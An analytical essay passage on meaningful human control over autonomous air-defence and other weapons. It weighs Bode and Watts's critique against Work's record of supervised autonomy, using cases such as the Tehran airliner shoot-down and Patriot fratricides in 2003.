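Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that a person who has to approve an attack may not be able to judge it. Their study for Drone Wars UK covers 28 air-defence systems and examines several shoot-downs in detail. They think an operator needs an understanding of how the system picks targets and where it goes wrong, enough knowledge of the wider situation, and the ability to question what the computer recommends. They found that crews often lacked these and call the resulting control "meaningless".

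Short engagement times are part of the problem. Several close-in systems need only about six seconds from detection to firing in automatic mode. The Russian S-400 reportedly needs nine or ten, and can engage 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts argue that when a system works at machine speed, the difference between approving a shot and having a few seconds to veto one can disappear, though it is large in principle. A crew with 30 seconds to respond to six missiles has five seconds for each, which gives it a strong reason to approve whatever the computer suggests.

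Bode and Watts describe a case in which a person was probably in the loop. In January 2020 an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 missile system shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran. The crew had heard warnings of incoming cruise missiles, could not reach its superiors and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. The system's mode is not public, but Bode and Watts infer that it was manual because the software would not have classified an airliner as a cruise missile, given how differently the two fly.

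Official statements about human approval can hide how little it involves. According to the same study, a 1987 US law forbids missile defences to use lethal force without an "affirmative human decision", but nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley thinks the law has had little effect and that "a warm body" at the controls satisfies it. In 2014 Lord Astor, answering for the British Ministry of Defence, said that a human had to authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. Either British crews kept the gun in manual mode, or he counted switching it to automatic as authorisation.

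"Meaningless" still seems too strong as a general verdict. The detailed cases are all failures. Correct refusals to fire would be the best evidence that approval works, but they don't prompt public inquiries, and there is no public count of them. The failures also differ, as Bode and Watts recognise. Patriot crews trusted the computer too much, while the Vincennes crew disregarded correct data. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to judge targets without relying on the machine's assessment at all, but that rule could have made things worse on the Vincennes.

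Much also depends on what the operator can see. Thales, which makes the Crotale missile system, says the system's camera lets a crew distinguish a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, when both would appear as marks on a radar screen. A Harop operator who has watched a building for an hour has far more information to go on than a Phalanx operator who has just read "recommend fire", although both are in the loop.

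ARI wants Congress to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could get waivers, and time-critical defences would be exempt. The rule would be easy to meet with a sentry gun, since a person on foot may take minutes to come within range. Most of the crews Bode and Watts worry about would not be guaranteed those five seconds, because their weapons would be exempt as time-critical defences.

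### The record of supervised use

Work draws a more reassuring lesson from the same weapons. He argues that the United States has used autonomous functions safely and reliably in combat for eight decades, and that it has restricted the most autonomous weapons by target, area and time. One example is the CAPTOR mine, which entered service in 1979. It sat anchored in deep water, listened for submarines and ignored ships on the surface. If it detected a hostile submarine, it was to release a torpedo without human approval. An operator would have added little, because there was nothing civilian to hit at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the mines were.

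At least one critic, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, has accepted part of this case. According to Drone Wars UK, the campaign wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and the Israeli Iron Dome seemed to stay within meaningful human control because they work within tight limits, attack munitions instead of people and let a human override them.

Work also argues that approving every step can be impractical. The CBU-105, an American bomb used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds and attacks an armoured vehicle on its own within seconds. If a person had to approve each attack, the bomb would need 40 operators, all looking at a group of vehicles that somebody had already decided to attack.

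The eight-decade record is less impressive than it sounds, though. Work counts from a homing torpedo of 1943, and many of his examples are weapons fired at targets that a person had chosen. The fully autonomous ones are newer and have been used less in combat. A version of the Tomahawk missile that could search for ships was never used in combat. Time in service is also a poor measure of safety, because a mode can attack the wrong target only while it is switched on. The real test is using it when there are many things it might wrongly attack, as with Patriot in 2003. Work mentions the Vincennes incident as a mistake that better automation might have prevented, but leaves out the Patriot shoot-downs.

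His history supports a narrower claim, that people can confine an autonomous mode when almost everything that fits the target profile is military, few other people are nearby, and somebody can switch the mode off quickly. Aegis often meets those conditions in the open sea, but a drone that searches a road for trucks without a radio link may meet none of them.

An article in War on the Rocks argues that a human in the loop sometimes works less well than no human, for example when a ship has to defend itself at superhuman speed. The result depends on two kinds of error, because a person who must approve every shot will stop some of the wrong ones but will also refuse some of the right ones or approve them too late. Suppose an operator catches half of the computer's mistakes and fails to stop one real missile in ten. In 2003, American Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles and two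 friendly aircraft. At those rates, the operator would on average have saved one aircraft and let about one missile through. If there had been 90 missiles and the computer had made the same two mistakes, the operator would still have saved one aircraft but let nine missiles through.

Both rates are assumptions, but any operator who makes some errors of each kind faces the same trade-off. Human approval is worth more when there are many friendly aircraft in the sky and less when there are many missiles, and conditions can shift from one to the other within an hour. An Aegis or Patriot crew can change mode in response if someone notices the shift in time. The crew of a Harpy, or of a drone without an antenna, has to guess before launch which conditions the weapon will meet.
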